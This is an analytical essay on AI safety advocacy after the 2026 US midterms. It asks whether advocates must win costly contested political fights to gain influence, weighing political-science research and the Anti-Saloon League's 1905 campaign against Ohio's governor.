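# Does AI Safety Advocacy Need to Win Costly Political Fights Before It Can Steer Outcomes?

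## The claim and the AI safety field it is about

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In the United States midterm elections of November 2026, super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) fought over how strictly to regulate AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that cryptocurrency and AI committees put into competitive races had backed losing candidates. The field was already divided over whether its advocates have to beat organised opponents in public before politicians and companies will heed them, or whether such fights would use up the expert credibility and broad public goodwill that give them influence now, and the elections did not settle the question.

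### What the claim requires

The full claim is that people who want to steer outcomes in AI must first secure a visible, costly, contested win. Steering outcomes means changing what governments or companies do about a technology, in the intended direction and for long enough to matter. A contested win is a political outcome that a group secures despite organised opposition. The win is costly if it uses up or risks the group's money, allies, reputation or freedom to bargain.

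The claim is about visible wins in contested political fights. A safety rule that nobody minds doesn't count, however good it is. Heavy spending doesn't count either if the campaign fails. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First, a network of super PACs that favours stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, which he lost. The win has to be visible because the claim is about people who were not in the fight. A senator who never hears of a victory in a state legislature has no reason to act on it. Politicians do watch for such signals. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that many of them would wait until after the midterms and look at the polling and the spending before deciding what to say about AI.

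To test the claim, we have to treat the political win and the influence that follows as separate events. A state safety law passed over AI companies' objections is both a contested win and a steered outcome. If the same event could count as both, the claim would be true by definition wherever opponents exist, and no evidence could bear on it. The law's passage should therefore count only as the win, and the influence should be measured by whether other legislatures or companies later behave differently because it passed.

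People who say that AI safety "has to win fights" can mean three things of very different strength.

- **Wins are necessary.** Nobody steers outcomes without a prior costly win. One clear case of lasting influence without such a win refutes this.
- **Wins help.** A group that has won a fight gets more influence than it would otherwise have had. No single case can refute this, because it is a claim about averages, and testing it takes a comparison between groups that won and similar groups that did not.
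- **Wins are necessary once opponents have organised.** Experts may get their way quietly while nobody is trying to stop them, but not afterwards. To refute this, a case must have organised opponents in it from the start.

The conditional version matters most for AI safety in the United States, because its condition now holds there. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. A case where scientists persuaded a government before any such group existed is evidence against the strict version but not the conditional one.

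### The field and its money

The main worry in AI safety is that companies will build systems more capable than people at most kinds of work before anyone knows how to control them. Many in the field also worry that AI will help people make biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, treats loss of control and engineered pandemics as real risks that could kill a large share of humanity. Technical researchers study the systems, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities. The claim is mostly about governance staff, who work on laws, standards and company rules.

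A few philanthropists pay for most of this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the 2025 giving of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at about $400 million, more than six times that of the next funder on the list. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and its forecast of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026 seems doubtful because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. The letter reports that grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

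AI companies and their staff are a newer source of money. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. In the July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht expected much more to come from employees of AI companies once those companies went public.

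### From a paper to a clause in a law

Most governance staff follow a research-and-policy model. They seek influence by doing research, giving expert advice, drafting policy and placing colleagues in government and companies, and they make little use of voters or public pressure. GovAI, one of the largest institutes in the field, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that its two tasks are to produce analysis for decision-makers and to train people who can relieve the shortage of expertise in those decision-makers' institutions.

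An AI safety rule might require developers to let experts attack a new model in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. First, a researcher publishes a paper showing that such attacks find faults that ordinary checks miss. An analyst at a think tank uses the finding to recommend which models the rule should cover, who should run the tests and who should see the results. A lawyer turns the recommendation into statutory text, with definitions and a penalty. Advocates then take the text to the few officials drafting a bill, some of whom may have come out of the same training programmes, and one official adds it to the bill. After the vote, an agency has to hire people who understand the tests well enough to enforce the clause.

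The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows the later steps of this route. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the Act's red-teaming and transparency requirements. The article also credits this "inside game" with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading companies to test those companies' models.

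Placing people takes longer than writing papers, and funders have treated it as an investment. In 2019, Coefficient Giving first funded the programme that became MATS, then a student side project, with a $250,000 grant. MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 people several times a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some in government institutes and at the biggest AI companies.

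Officials listen to people who bring them no votes because those people know things the officials need. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which a network of experts tends to persuade:

1. The issue is uncertain and salient, meaning that it weighs with people compared with other issues.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
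3. The subject has respected data and technical content, and the experts' aims fit the norms of the institutions they address.
4. The experts arrive at an early or technocratic phase of policymaking.
5. They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Belfield judged in 2020 that all five favoured the AI community, which he defined broadly to include engineers and campaigners as well as safety researchers. He also expected the terms of debate to become more fixed and the subject more political, so that the window for influence might shrink, though he thought it unlikely to close. That forecast is consistent with the conditional version of the claim but does not establish it, since experts who lose the advantage of arriving early may keep the other four.

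### How large the field is, and how much of it campaigns

Segerie gives two sets of figures that people in this debate rely on: about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States, and roughly 45 non-technical organisations with about 500 people. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. Both sets of figures match their sources, but with qualifications that change what they can prove.

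The ratio comes from a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, who found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Segerie's summary applies it to "US AI safety", but Green-Lowe counted only governance staff, not technical researchers. He sorted people by job title, using websites and LinkedIn pages, and did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot readily repeat the count. He also left out his own organisation's ten staff, who were about to lose their funding. Adding all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Also adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he excluded, would raise it to 3.4. Between three and four researchers per advocate is a fair reading, though Green-Lowe was arguing at the time that funders should pay for more advocacy.

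The headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Its updated text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 full-time equivalents, but the table below still adds up to 45 and 489. These figures are worldwide and include people who could not run a political campaign. The European AI Office, the British institute and its American counterpart account for 85 of the 489, and policy teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for another 20. Readers of the post thought McAleese had overcounted at some broad academic centres and missed people who do safety work without using the label. He estimates that the technical side has about 600 people, bringing the total to about 1,100, compared with his estimate of 400 in 2022.

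Segerie combines the two sources to say that only about a fifth of the 500 are "knocking on doors", but this applies an American ratio to a worldwide total. McAleese's table offers a better check. The organisations he labels as advocacy groups employ 79 of the 489, or about one in six, so both counts show an imbalance.

The staffing figures support the claim less than they appear to, because they show a shortage of people to persuade policymakers, not a shortage of political victories. The advocacy that Segerie wants more of consists largely of repeated private meetings with the 100 to 1,000 people who set, draft and enforce AI policy. He estimates that some 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that roughly three push for safety even at some disadvantage to themselves. He attributes these low numbers mainly to conversations that never took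 place. Private meetings belong to the research-and-policy model, and a field could hire a thousand more people to hold them without entering a single contested fight.

### Four questions for any case

Historical cases can help to separate those diagnoses if each one answers the same four questions.

**Was there organised opposition?** Organised opposition means groups with money, members or votes that were trying to stop this particular outcome, rather than doubters or indifferent officials. A case without such groups cannot test the conditional version of the claim.

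**Did a contested win come first?** Answering this requires checking the dates and considering other causes, since a disaster, a change of government or a cheap new technology may have produced both the win and the later influence.

The money spent on a political win is the easiest cost to find and often the least important. The limits that allies place on a group can matter more. Leicht argues that some AI safety groups have less room to trade state AI laws for federal safety rules because they joined a broad coalition to protect those laws, and many of its members would never accept that trade.

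**Did the influence last?** Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a success for insider advocacy, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Victories won through public political fights may prove just as fragile, so the question applies to both kinds of success.

The choice of cases matters as much as the questions. Campaigners tend to cite famous movements, which are famous because they won. Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he drew hope from British abolitionists, who were "very successful, very quickly" in changing the public's mind. Transformer pointed out that two decades passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the Act that banned the slave trade. Segerie also cites a famous movement, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear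 Weapons, which united hundreds of organisations behind one demand and won a Nobel Peace Prize. When the treaty it fought for took effect in 2021, no nuclear-armed state had joined.

Studying only successful movements can make public fights look more effective than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 movements fight in public, 20 work quietly, and one in ten of each group succeeds. Eight of the ten successes will be movements that fought, even though fighting made no difference to their chances.

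The sample also overrepresents famous cases. A public fight leaves speeches, heroes and anniversaries, while a rule that officials adopted on expert advice may leave only a technical annex. People therefore forget quiet successes and see contested wins as more necessary than they were.

The remedy is to deliberately include cases that nobody would choose as an inspiration. The United States climate bill of 2009–2010 is one, because its backers organised, spent heavily and lost. The agreements on genetic engineering in the 1970s and on the ozone layer in the 1980s belong in the sample because experts led them. A few hand-picked cases still cannot measure how much a win helps on average. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute the strict version of the claim, and any case where experts prevailed against opponents who were already organised can count against the conditional version.

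## How winning a political fight could create influence

The claim holds only if a victory influences politicians who had no part in the fight. The usual explanation is that these politicians fear losing their own seats. Legislators seldom know how many voters would punish them for opposing a particular group, so a colleague's defeat gives them some evidence. A group that legislators believe can unseat them is an electoral threat, and it may be able to change their votes without fighting again.

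### Why legislators give some groups access

John Mark Hansen's *Gaining Access* develops a version of this idea from the history of the American farm lobby between 1919 and 1981. Members of Congress want to be re-elected but are unsure which positions will help. Advocates tell them what voters at home will reward and give them favourable publicity among those voters. In return, members grant the advocates access, meaning they seriously consider the advocates' views but may still vote the other way. Members have time for only a few such advisers, so groups compete for access.

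Hansen argues that a group gains access when it serves legislators' re-election better than its rivals do and legislators expect the circumstances that gave it this advantage to recur. An upset such as the 1905 defeat of Ohio's governor, which the Anti-Saloon League helped bring about, is good evidence that a group has the advantage. It is weaker evidence that the circumstances will recur, because politicians can attribute a single defeat to an unusual year or a bad candidate.

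A group with members in every district and a record of predicting local opinion correctly could meet both conditions without unseating anyone. Hansen's theory therefore supports the view that wins help, but not that they are necessary.

A group can also lose its access. In its review of the book, FEE, a free-market think tank, recounts how the Farm Bureau lost its leading position to groups that each spoke for a single commodity, such as dairy. Those groups had the advantage of specialising, and in the 1950s and 1960s they tended to support existing farm programmes while the Bureau worked against them. For AI safety, the recurrence condition looks like the harder one to meet. Public worry about AI may well last, but a legislator who saw a colleague lose an election over chatbots and children has little reason to expect the same result over loss of control of AI.

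### What one result tells a legislator

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new group is strong, meaning it can move enough votes to decide close elections. The group tries to unseat an incumbent in a close race. If the group is strong, the incumbent has a 60% chance of losing. If it is weak, the incumbent still has a 20% chance of losing, for unrelated reasons. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others.

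There is a 0.12 chance that the group is strong and the incumbent loses (0.2 × 0.6), and a 0.16 chance that the group is weak and the incumbent loses anyway (0.8 × 0.2), so the total chance of a defeat is 0.28. A defeat should therefore raise the legislator's belief that the group is strong from 0.2 to about 0.43 (0.12 / 0.28). If the incumbent survives, that belief should fall to about 0.11 (0.08 / 0.72).

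Other kinds of contest give very different results. In each row below, the legislator starts at 0.2.

| Contest | Chance of success if strong | Chance of success if weak | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseating an incumbent in a close race | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Backing the favourite in a safe seat | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Unseating an incumbent already in trouble | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
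| Unseating an incumbent against long odds | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

A legislator learns about a group's strength from its success only if a weak group would have been much less likely to succeed. Wins in safe seats don't meet this condition, so the overall win rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, isn't enough to judge its strength. Nor do wins against incumbents whom a scandal or a national swing was likely to remove anyway. To show its strength, a group has to enter races it could lose. Losing a long shot does little damage to a group's reputation, but long shots almost always fail.

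In the close race, the group fails 72% of the time, and each failure makes it look weaker than if it had stayed out. On average, a legislator who reasons correctly will think the group is as strong as they did before the fight (0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2). So fighting can't raise a group's average reputation among people who reason well and don't know how strong it is. It can increase the group's influence only if influence depends on crossing some threshold.

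If legislators start to give way when their belief reaches 0.4, a group at 0.2 has no influence to lose, and a fight gives it a 28% chance of gaining some. If they give way at 0.15 instead, the group already has influence and has a 72% chance of losing it in a fight. The disagreement within AI safety may be partly about which of these positions the field is in, since risking a fight makes sense if politicians ignore the field but not if they already listen.

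Groups often know more about their own strength than legislators do. A strong group wins the close race 60% of the time, so it can expect the legislator to put the probability that it is strong at about 0.30 after a fight, compared with about 0.17 for a weak group. Strong groups therefore have more reason to fight, though they still lose 40% of the time and look weaker when they do.

Hansen's point about recurrence can be added to the same calculation. In the example, a strong opponent raises an incumbent's chance of losing by 0.4. A legislator who believes with probability 0.43 that the group is strong, and is sure the issue will come up again, faces an added risk of about 0.17. If the legislator thinks there is only an even chance that it will come up again, the added risk drops to about 0.09. That is close to the 0.08 the legislator would have faced before the upset if recurrence had been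 certain, so doubt about whether the issue will return can cancel almost everything the group gained by winning.

### Costly action is not the same as a costly win

Research on political signals gives another reason to think that effort matters. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, asked why a leader should pay attention to a protest. Protesting takes effort, so people who don't care much stay at home, and the leader can learn something about opinion from the size of the crowd. But some extremists will turn out whatever they privately know, to sway the decision. A sensible leader discounts them and takes notice when more people turn out than expected. By this reasoning, a senator learns very little from a petition signed by people who work in AI safety, because they would have signed it anyway.

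Gause (2022), in *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, applied similar reasoning to groups with different resources. Groups with little money or time can protest only when they care intensely, while well-resourced groups can protest about almost anything. A protest by a poor group is therefore a more credible sign that its members will remember the issue at the next election. Gause's theory predicts that legislators will support such groups more often than richer ones, and Gause reports that they do. Legislators' electoral vulnerability changed the strength of their response but seldom its direction. This suggests that fear of losing was not their only motive, since legislators in safe seats would otherwise have had little reason to respond.

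In Gause's theory, the signal comes from the effort people put in, whether or not they succeed. A failed protest can therefore still carry information, which counts against the idea that only a win can create influence. The theory also suggests a problem for a field that relies on a few rich donors, because a $15 million advertising campaign shows that its funders have money but is much weaker evidence of how many voters care. Even if legislators respond, outcomes may not change. In UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause notes that legislators who want to address an issue often fail to bring about meaningful improvements.

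### Influence without an earlier victory

A legislator who expects voters to be angry about an AI disaster may support safety rules in advance to avoid losing their seat, even if nobody has organised those voters. This is the most direct route from broad, unorganised support to policy, and it weakens the claim that a group needs a win of its own. It may still depend on other groups' earlier wins. Legislators worry about voters partly because they have seen such groups turn quiet discontent into lost seats. They also have to think it likely that somebody will remind voters of the issue before the election.

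In quiet politics, by contrast, experts and organised interests settle policy while the public pays little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper studied the rules on who can take control of companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When few voters cared about those rules, managers largely got the ones they wanted. Their power came mainly from superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, rather than from campaign donations. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), Culpepper concludes that business power "goes down as political salience goes up". In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), written after populist movements had made politics much noisier, Culpepper judged that quiet politics still seemed alive and well.

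AI safety staff who advise officials also depend on lobbying capacity and deference, so Culpepper's work explains how they can have influence without votes. But it is mainly a theory of why business wins. AI companies know more about their own systems than any outside adviser, and they can hire more lobbyists. Low public attention helps the safety staff while companies have no strong objection to a rule, but it may help the companies more once they oppose it. That fits the conditional version of the claim but doesn't prove it, because attention can rise without anybody winning a political fight.

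Experts have a better chance of influencing policy when officials do not know what they want. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to them for advice on complex and unfamiliar problems. The experts explain what causes what, which helps a government work out its own interests. They also frame the issue for debate, propose specific policies and point out where negotiators might agree. A government that has accepted the experts' account of the problem may then adopt their solution without feeling pressured.

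Such influence may shrink as the terms of debate become fixed, as Belfield warned, but it can last if the experts have helped build an agency or treaty body that keeps using their methods. The theory is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Researchers who pick cases because experts visibly mattered in them can show how expert influence works, but not how often experts fail.

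A group can also shape policy by controlling which questions come up. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by looking at actual decisions and asking who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this misses the power to confine decisions to politically safe issues. A committee chair who never schedules a hearing on loss of control can defeat the issue without anyone voting against it. Safety advocates can use the same power by writing the first draft of a bill, because they then decide which models it covers and everyone else argues about that draft.

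This second kind of power is hard to test because a researcher has to explain something that did not happen. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) complained that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate issues that somebody had secretly kept off the agenda from issues that the ordinary workings of the system had left out. He also thought that careful study of decisions could do everything the new concept required. The objection is fair, but the problem remains. A historian who finds no organised opposition to a safety agreement still has to ask whether potential opponents had already removed everything they disliked, because if they had, the case is a poor example of experts winning quietly.

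### Why the losing side goes public

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that the crowd can join. The result depends on who gets involved. A dispute that stays private favours whichever side is stronger in private, so the losing side has a reason to bring in more people, which the winning side has a reason to prevent. A safety group that has lost the argument in a committee room might go to the press, to voters or to a different legislature.

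Data on lobbying in Washington are consistent with this. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of existing policy engage in far fewer activities than those who want to change it. Defenders can often wait, while challengers have to persuade people who have no particular reason to pay attention.

Widening a conflict is still risky because the newcomers bring their own aims. Voters who join a fight over AI may care about jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots. They may take control of the issue from the companies without giving it to the advocates who recruited them.

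Schattschneider's argument also makes it harder to compare groups that fought with groups that did not. If groups go public because they are losing, the ones that fight start from a worse position and could succeed less often than quiet groups even if fighting improved their chances. This bias makes public fights look less effective than they are, while the fame of victorious movements makes them look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so counting successes cannot show whether fighting helps.

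### How often challengers and lobbyists succeed

William Gamson, a sociologist, tried to avoid relying on famous cases by sampling 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945, many of them now little known. He scored each group on acceptance, meaning that its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it spoke for, and on new advantages, meaning that those people got what the group was asking for. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010), a review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues, describes Gamson's study as one of the few that could bear on whether movements matter in general. Most of the groups had some success, though it often depended on their goals, actions and organisation. Groups with a bureaucratic structure were more likely to win new advantages.

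Gamson's two outcomes roughly match the distinction between influence and a result, but his scores record how each challenge turned out and don't show whether beating an opponent made officials more willing to listen. A group could win acceptance through a strike, through negotiation or because a friendly party took office. To test the claim, someone would have to date each victory and each concession in the 53 histories.

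The largest study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, covered 98 issues chosen at random from those that lobbyists were working on in the federal government. Baumgartner's class slides on the project, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008), give the number of competing sides as 214. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*, the researchers followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. They added up each group's members, budget, revenue, staff, hired lobbyists, and spending on lobbying and campaigns, and recorded who got what they wanted.

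According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. If a well-staffed AI safety campaign fails to change federal policy within four years, that is an ordinary result and not a sign that politicians ignore AI safety in particular. The weak effect of resources also counts against the idea that heavy spending is enough to gain influence.

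The study's measures of resources don't include whether a group had won a political fight before, so its results can't show whether past wins help. It also covers only issues that already had lobbyists, which leaves out the issues Bachrach and Baratz thought powerful people kept off the agenda.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) comes closer to the claim. It tries to reconcile the 98-issue study with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a small set of leading interest groups do help to predict policy. The foundation argues that the resources of all the groups on each side tend to cancel out, while a few entrenched groups keep their advantage. Earlier success changes how groups behave, which can lead to more success. But most of that earlier success came from defending existing policy, with only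 "a bit of offensive success". AI safety groups mostly want new rules, so a history of blocking change is a doubtful guide to what they would gain from a win.

### A test that used the weather

Comparing places with large and small protests doesn't reliably show what protests achieve, because people protest where opinion is already on their side. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the United States that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain keeps people at home, and among places equally likely to get rain, whether it fell that day was a matter of luck. The researchers could therefore compare rainy places with dry ones that were otherwise similar.

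Rain cut attendance at the rallies roughly in half. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher in counties where the weather had been dry on the day of the rallies. If the whole effect came through attendance, each extra protester brought in about 12 extra Republican votes. Dry weather also made a Democratic incumbent about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

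Representatives from dry districts voted more conservatively in 2009, the year before the midterms, scoring 1.9 to 2.8 points higher on the American Conservative Union's scale from 0 to 100. For 2010 the difference was 3.2 to 4.3 points, or about one extra conservative vote among the 24 that the group scored. That is a small change, since the average Republican and the average Democrat were about 85 points apart. Still, politicians appear to have moved before the movement had won a midterm election, as one would expect if they were anticipating voters' reactions.

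That early result is less secure than the election result. When Madestam and colleagues measured rain only within ten miles of each district's centre, the 2009 effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They also ran the analysis with rainfall from hundreds of other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies for it to affect. About 9% of those days produced an effect on the Republican vote at least as large as the real one, in either direction. For all the outcomes taken together, the figure was only 2.9%. There is fairly strong evidence that the rallies mattered, but only suggestive evidence that they changed votes in Congress as early as 2009.

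The study also casts doubt on signalling as a full explanation. Legislators can see the weather, so they should have allowed for it when judging crowd sizes. If they didn't, later polls and meetings should have corrected the mistake and narrowed the difference between dry and rainy districts, but the difference was, if anything, larger in 2010. Madestam and colleagues concluded that the rallies had changed what people wanted, probably because protesters met one another, founded local groups and persuaded their neighbours. The Tea Party rallies therefore seem to have made the movement stronger, whereas the fight in the worked example only revealed a group's fixed strength. If AI safety campaigns can do the same as the rallies, a group might gain influence even from a fight it loses.

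It is unclear how far this carries over to AI safety. The Tea Party had mass support and a major party that already agreed with much of what it wanted. AI safety has neither an established mass membership nor such a party. The study also compares large rallies with small ones, rather than groups that won a contested fight with similar groups that lost.

### What research on movements says about elections

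The review by Amenta and colleagues covers 45 articles on the political effects of movements, published between 2001 and 2009 in five leading sociology journals. Together, the articles examined 54 movements or movement organisations. The reviewers judged the influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12 and absent in three, and in one case the movement harmed itself. These results are less encouraging for public campaigning than they look, because the sample leans heavily towards the largest movements, such as those for civil rights and women's rights. Influence was weak, absent or negative in only 3 of 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements, compared with 13 of 30 analyses of the rest.

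In 47 of the 50 cases where a movement had a positive effect, the size of that effect depended on something else, most often which party held power. Protest worked best at getting an issue onto the agenda and less well at the later stages, when legislators settle the details and vote. The reviewers also found that movements struggle when the political or material stakes are large, because powerful opponents are more likely to appear. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, now involves such stakes.

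On elections, the review gives advocates of costly wins only partial support. It suggests that a national movement with far-reaching goals in the United States is likely to need five things at once:

- a favourable balance between the parties
- an issue that is already on the agenda
- a high level of organisation
- credible arguments for both elites and the public
- forceful action, such as campaigns to punish opponents and help friends at the polls

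The last item resembles the claim, but it requires a believable campaign, not a prior victory. It is also one condition among several, so a group could win an election and still have no influence. The reviewers add that electoral action has "rarely been shown to be influential", largely because few researchers have studied it. Only one of the 54 cases concerned election results, and it was the one with the negative effect. In that case, dividing people into "us" and "them" attracted members to the Ku Klux Klan but hurt its election results.

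The review's best evidence that election victories can advance a movement's goals comes from the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement for old-age pensions. Its support helped candidates it endorsed to win, and once in office they increased spending on old-age programmes. The movement gained partly by putting allies into office, which, unlike the mechanism in the worked example, doesn't require other politicians to fear it. The review also finds some sign of pressure, since senators' willingness to vote for a pension bill depended partly on the movement's electoral work.

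The movement's popularity also caused it trouble. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it had too few lobbyists in Washington and could not present coherent testimony to Congress. Its call for pensions of $200 a month helped recruit those members, but opponents later used that figure to turn the public against the movement's own bill, which asked for much less.

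## The Anti-Saloon League and the Ohio governor's race of 1905

The Anti-Saloon League is the clearest historical case for the claim. Howard Hyde Russell, a minister and former lawyer, founded it in Ohio in 1893 to stop the sale of alcohol in the United States. It opposed one of the country's largest industries, campaigned to unseat Ohio's governor in 1905, and secured a constitutional ban in 1919. The ban took effect in 1920 and lasted less than fourteen years.

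### How a minority could decide elections

Earlier temperance groups had hundreds of thousands of supporters but little influence over legislators. In Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, the historian Daniel Okrent attributes this partly to their scattered aims. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned on subjects from public ownership of utilities to vegetarianism, and the Prohibition Party had added forest conservation to its platform. The League asked politicians only for their votes on alcohol. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) explains that it never ran its own candidates and would back a politician of either party, even one who drank, if he voted its way.

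Protestant churches gave the League money, members and a way to reach them. The League kept lists of voters who cared about alcohol, tracked how officials voted and publicised their records before elections. Wayne Wheeler, its Ohio lawyer and later its chief lobbyist, kept a card index on public officials, according to Westerville Public Library's *Wayne Wheeler*. Early in his career he cycled from house to house to defeat a state senator.

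Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked the way party bosses did, "with minorities". If 92 of every 100 voters split evenly between two candidates and the other eight vote only on alcohol, those eight decide the election. But in a referendum on alcohol, they count for no more than any other eight voters. This helps explain why the League could threaten governors in Ohio but kept losing statewide votes on prohibition. According to a history from Ohio State University, hosted by DRCNet and prepared with help from the historian K. Austin Kerr, the League's leaders knew they could count on only about 400,000 of well over a million voters.

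By the time of its quarrel with the governor, the League had reportedly opposed 70 sitting Ohio legislators, nearly half the total, and seen all of them leave office. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have lost anyway. But it means the League was already powerful before 1905 and had gained its power by winning contests.

### The campaign against Herrick

The League wanted a local-option law that would let voters in a residential district close its saloons by majority vote. Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican banker, threatened to veto the bill unless legislators changed it. They removed the features that brewers and saloon owners disliked most, and he signed it. Smithsonian magazine dates the signing to 1905, but the League had already adopted resolutions against Herrick by November 1904.

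Herrick looked hard to beat. He had won in 1903 by the largest margin in the state's history, and Republicans had lost only one race for governor in almost two decades. He had also pleased many churchgoers by vetoing a bill to legalise betting at racetracks. According to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, the League first looked for a Republican to challenge him for the nomination. When that failed, it backed the Democrat, John Pattison, who supported temperance. This was a costly fight because the League was publicly opposing the state's dominant party and would have looked much weaker if Herrick had won.

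The League held more than 300 rallies against Herrick. Shortly before the election, Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the Brewers' Association asked its members to support Herrick quietly. Wheeler had the letter photographed and sent thousands of copies to churches in time for Sunday services.

Herrick lost on 7 November 1905, and The Commoner (1905), a Democratic weekly, reported the result in its 17 November issue. Some reference works put the race in 1906, perhaps because Pattison took office that January. The first two rows below use the totals in Ohio Politicals' *Ohio Governor Election Results 1901-1929*, and the third shows the next race.

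| Year | Republican | Democrat | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Herrick, 475,560 | Johnson, 361,748 | Republican by 113,812 |
| 1905 | Herrick, 430,617 | Pattison, 473,264 | Democrat by 42,647 |
| 1908 | Harris, 533,197 | Harmon, 552,569 | Democrat by 19,372 |

### What else could have beaten him

Newspapers at the time gave the League only part of the credit. The Commoner attributed the result to a revolt against George Cox, the Republican boss of Cincinnati, to the Republican convention's refusal to endorse railway rate regulation, and to the temperance vote. Joseph Foraker, a Republican senator who opposed the railway measure, blamed the revolt against bosses. Both had reasons to prefer their explanations, but they agreed about Cox. A month before the vote, *Big Revolt On* (1905), a dispatch in The Commoner, had called Cox "the real issue" and hardly mentioned alcohol.

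The city results support that view. Democrats won the mayor's office in Cincinnati by 15,000 votes. Cincinnati was a major brewing city as well as Cox's home, so the League is unlikely to have caused that result.

The best evidence for the League's role in Herrick's defeat is that every other Republican running statewide won. Cox had picked the whole ticket, and *Big Revolt On* urged voters to defeat all of it because beating Herrick alone would leave Cox in control. The League's campaign explains why voters singled out Herrick, but a general revolt against Cox doesn't.

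But others besides the League's supporters had particular grievances against Herrick. The National Governors Association's *Myron Timothy Herrick* notes that his racetrack veto alienated leaders in Cleveland, and that his changes to the local-option bill annoyed both the liquor side and some churches. He was also the obvious person to punish for Cox's behaviour, because he headed the ticket.

Democratic organisation probably helped Pattison too. The party's managers had set out to win back everyone who voted for William Jennings Bryan, their presidential candidate in 1896. Bryan received 478,822 votes in Ohio that year, and Pattison came within 5,558 of that total. Pattison won about 111,500 more votes than the Democratic candidate had in 1903, while Herrick lost only about 45,000, so Republicans switching sides cannot account for the whole change.

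Herrick would have won if 21,324 of Pattison's voters, about 2.3% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The League and the revolt against Cox could each easily have moved that many people, so Herrick might have won if either had been absent. It is reasonable to believe that the League made the difference, but not that it beat Herrick by itself.

### What politicians believed

The League gained very little directly from the win. Pattison died in June 1906, about five months after taking office, so most of the win's lasting effect had to come from the lessons other politicians drew from it.

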